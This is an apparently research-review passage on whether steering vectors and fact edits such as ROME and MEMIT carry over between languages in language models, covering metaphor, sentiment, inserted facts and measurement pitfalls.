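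It is less clear what the shared direction represents. Some of the figurative examples came from tweets and social media comments, so the vectors may partly represent informal or lively writing. In a test on English and Chinese captions, Liu and colleagues steered with an average of the other languages' vectors for the wrong figures of speech. This raised the rate of the intended figure of speech from 16.1% to 22.8%, while vectors for the right one raised it to 25.3%, so nearly three quarters of the gain didn't depend on using the right one.

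A small experiment with Qwen3-8B gives better evidence that metaphor itself can carry over between languages. It used 50 sentence pairs per language, each a metaphorical and a literal version of about the same meaning. The English vector raised the rate of metaphor in Chinese from 49% to 83%, and the Chinese vector raised it in English from 30% to 83%.

In Qwen3-8B, steering with vectors from other languages raised the share of mostly incoherent continuations from 1.5% to 20.9%. Even so, the share of continuations that contained the intended figure and were at least partly coherent rose from 8.5% to 17.9%.

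### Why Bengali was a good source and a poor target

In Qwen3-8B, Bengali was the best source of steering vectors but the worst target. For the three figures available in every language, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by an average of 22.6 points, while other languages' vectors lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.7. German showed the opposite pattern, as its vectors raised the rate in other languages by an average of 6.7 points, while theirs raised the rate in German by 19.4.

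To provide a useful vector, the model only has to process Bengali well enough for its activations to differ between figurative and plain text, but responding to a vector requires it to write a figure of speech in Bengali.

The models' responses to direct requests support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for the figure, Qwen3-8B produced it in 62.5% of its English answers but only 20.8% of its Bengali ones. Ministral produced it in 61.1% of its Bengali answers, and it also responded better to steering in Bengali.

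Part of the gap between Bengali and German comes from how the scores are averaged. A language's score as a source excludes that language as a target, so Bengali's average leaves out the hardest target and German's leaves out one of the easiest. If all sources worked equally well, Bengali would still score about 15.6 points and German about 11.6, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap.

As with Nguyen's question sets, these differences between targets distort the retained effect, which is about 10 for the Bengali vectors and 0.54 for the German ones.

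### Sentiment in eleven languages

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (November 2026), Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues asked whether a vector made from English words alone would work as well as one made from words in 11 languages. They used words rated from 0 to 1 for pleasantness, and made each vector by subtracting the average activation for words rated below 0.2 from the average for words rated above 0.8.

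They tested the English and multilingual vectors on 1,000 neutral sentences in each language, steering every continuation once toward positive and once toward negative sentiment. A continuation succeeded only if it had the intended sentiment and was in the right language. Each table cell gives the success rate with the English vector, then with the multilingual one. The languages are grouped by resource level, roughly how much text and other data exists for training models in them.

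| Resource level | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 88.2%, 87.0% | 41.8%, 40.7% | 43.8%, 42.8% |
| Middle: Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 69.3%, 71.8% | 20.9%, 23.4% | 25.1%, 26.5% |
| Low: Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 39.3%, 41.3% | 5.6%, 5.9% | 7.2%, 6.6% |

The choice of word list changed these averages by at most 2.5 points, far less than the differences between resource levels. The multilingual vector was reliably better for the middle group in all three models, but for the low group only in Gemma. The choice mattered more for some individual languages. In Gemma, the multilingual vector raised success in Basque from 54.7% to 60.7%, while in Qwen it lowered success in Chinese from 53.4% to 48.0%.

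The multilingual list includes words from every test language, so only the results for the English vector show whether an edit transfers to languages that weren't used to make it. Even these results don't come from one fixed edit, because Laurent and colleagues chose the set of layers separately for each test language. They chose the layers using the final success rates, so the test sentences are part of the discovery set.

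Part of the multilingual vector's advantage came from its shorter length. At high strengths, the longer English vectors often made the output in other languages nonsensical. In Hausa, Gemma succeeded in 54.6% of runs with the English vector and 58.9% with the multilingual one. Giving the English vector the same length and coefficient as the multilingual one raised its success rate to 56.1%. The remaining gap in success was not statistically significant, although the gap in sentiment alone was significant.

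A steering vector can also work poorly in another language even when the two languages' vectors are nearly parallel. In Llama 3.2, the English and Javanese sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, yet the English vector succeeded in only 4.7% of Javanese runs. The continuations had the right sentiment in 34.0% of the Javanese runs, but only 29.9% were in Javanese. Laurent and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model's continuations were in Javanese, so we can't tell how much of this failure the steering caused.

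### Facts edited in one language and tested in another

Fact edits have an extra obstacle. A researcher adds a steering vector whatever the input is, but a ROME edit acts only on inputs whose key resembles the edited one. Let k₁ be the key for a subject's English name and k₂ the key for its name in another language. The second name receives this share of the change that the edit makes for the first:

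s = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₂ / (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured s in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it peaked at about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. Even a perfect match wouldn't be enough, because the model also has to produce the answer in the other language. If r₁ is the change needed for the English answer and r₂ is the change needed for the answer in the other language, the edit falls short by r₂ − s·r₁. Verma and colleagues found that much of this shortfall was at right angles to r₁, so no value of s could remove it.

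In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 false facts, in both Chinese and English, about subjects important in Chinese culture. They inserted 1,000 of them into Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, one language at a time. The table shows generality, measured on paraphrased questions.

| Language of the edit | Generality in Chinese | Generality in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 56.7% | 18.7% |
| English | 44.9% | 39.1% |

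The English edits scored higher in Chinese than in English, probably because of how the score is calculated. With another editor, PMET, the model scored about 19.5% on the edited questions in English whether the edits were in English or Chinese, so the English edits had apparently done nothing, but generality in Chinese was still 43.1%. The score gives credit for each correct token, so a model can apparently reach about 43% in Chinese and 19% in English without learning the new facts. Compared with these baselines, almost nothing carried over in either direction with MEMIT. Editing each fact in both languages worked much better, with generality of 57.1% in Chinese and 38.9% in English.

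Hu and colleagues didn't test portability, which is whether a model can correctly answer questions that depend on an edited fact. Zhang and colleagues tested it after editing facts in English and Chinese together. With MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B, 61.9% of answers to English paraphrases and 64.8% of answers to Chinese ones matched the new fact exactly. Portability was only 3.1% in English and 4.0% in Chinese, so there was little to carry over to a third language. The group's own editor, which changes the neurons shared between languages, raised the paraphrase scores to 93.4% and 81.2% but left portability at 3.3% and 4.0%.

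Edits seem to spread more easily between related languages. Verma and colleagues inserted facts in English with AlphaEdit and counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. This happened in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that its editing method can spread a fact to other languages. In its example, a model is edited in English to say that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, then asked in Spanish where he worked.

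Editing every language directly is also difficult because the edits interfere with one another. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited 700 facts in each of 12 languages. With MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B, adding the 12 weight changes together reduced every score to zero. Calculating the changes with statistics pooled across languages gave average scores of 66% in English and 55% in Chinese. In general, though, no method they tried scored as well as editing a single language.

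### What can look like failed transfer

Poor translation can make a successful edit look like a failure. Hu and colleagues point out that benchmarks translated from English contain unnatural wording and many names that are obscure in the target language. Laurent and colleagues used a language model to translate their test sentences, and gave the translated words the same ratings as the English originals. It would help to test an edit made in the target language on the same translated questions, since poor translation would lower its score too.

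The judge may also be less accurate in some languages. Liu's judge had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.87 on labelled Bengali examples and at least 0.86 in every other language. In Laurent's study, human checkers found the judge's sentiment labels correct 96.7% of the time in English and 78% in Javanese.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share p of the outputs, and that the judge recognises a share t of the true cases and wrongly accepts a share f of the others. The measured rate is tp + f(1 − p), so if steering changes the true rate from p₀ to p₁, the measured change is

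(t − f)(p₁ − p₀)

If t is 0.95 and f is 0.02 in English, a true gain of 20 points appears as 18.6 points. If t is 0.70 and f is 0.10 in another language, the same gain appears as 12 points. The retained effect would then seem to be 0.65, even though the true effect was the same in both languages.

Differing baselines can have a similar effect. In Qwen3-8B, the English metaphor vector raised the rate of metaphor in English from 35.2% to 64.8%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. The same multiplication would raise Bengali's rate from 3.2% to only 10.1%, a gain of about 7 points instead of 30. But with Bengali's own metaphor vector, the rate was 2.8%, so the low baseline can't explain the whole failure.

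A high baseline can make a failed transfer look successful. After Verma's English edits with ROME, the new CounterFact answer was more probable than the old one in 72.6% of cases in German but only 50.8% in English. Since the edits were in English, the German score was probably high before any editing.

### Style, information and objectives

Metaphor and idiom are matters of style, because a writer can use them for any aim. Irony and sarcasm are style too, although they also express an attitude. An edited fact is information, which a system could use for many different objectives.

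Sentiment is somewhat closer to an objective, since a text can become positive through many different events. But Laurent's continuations were at most 128 tokens long, and the model faced no obstacle to making them positive. Refusal is closer still, because a model has to recognise and decline many kinds of request, but it is still a single kind of response rather than an outcome that a system has to reach in different ways. Refusal directions carry over well between languages in which a model has strong safety training, but some poorly covered languages yield no useful direction, as Ivanova found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026).

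To test whether an edited objective carries over to another language, researchers could find a vector that makes a text-based agent seek a blue box when the map and instructions are in English. They could then translate both into Hindi and put the box behind a locked door. They would first need to check that the unedited agent can fetch a key and open a door in Hindi.
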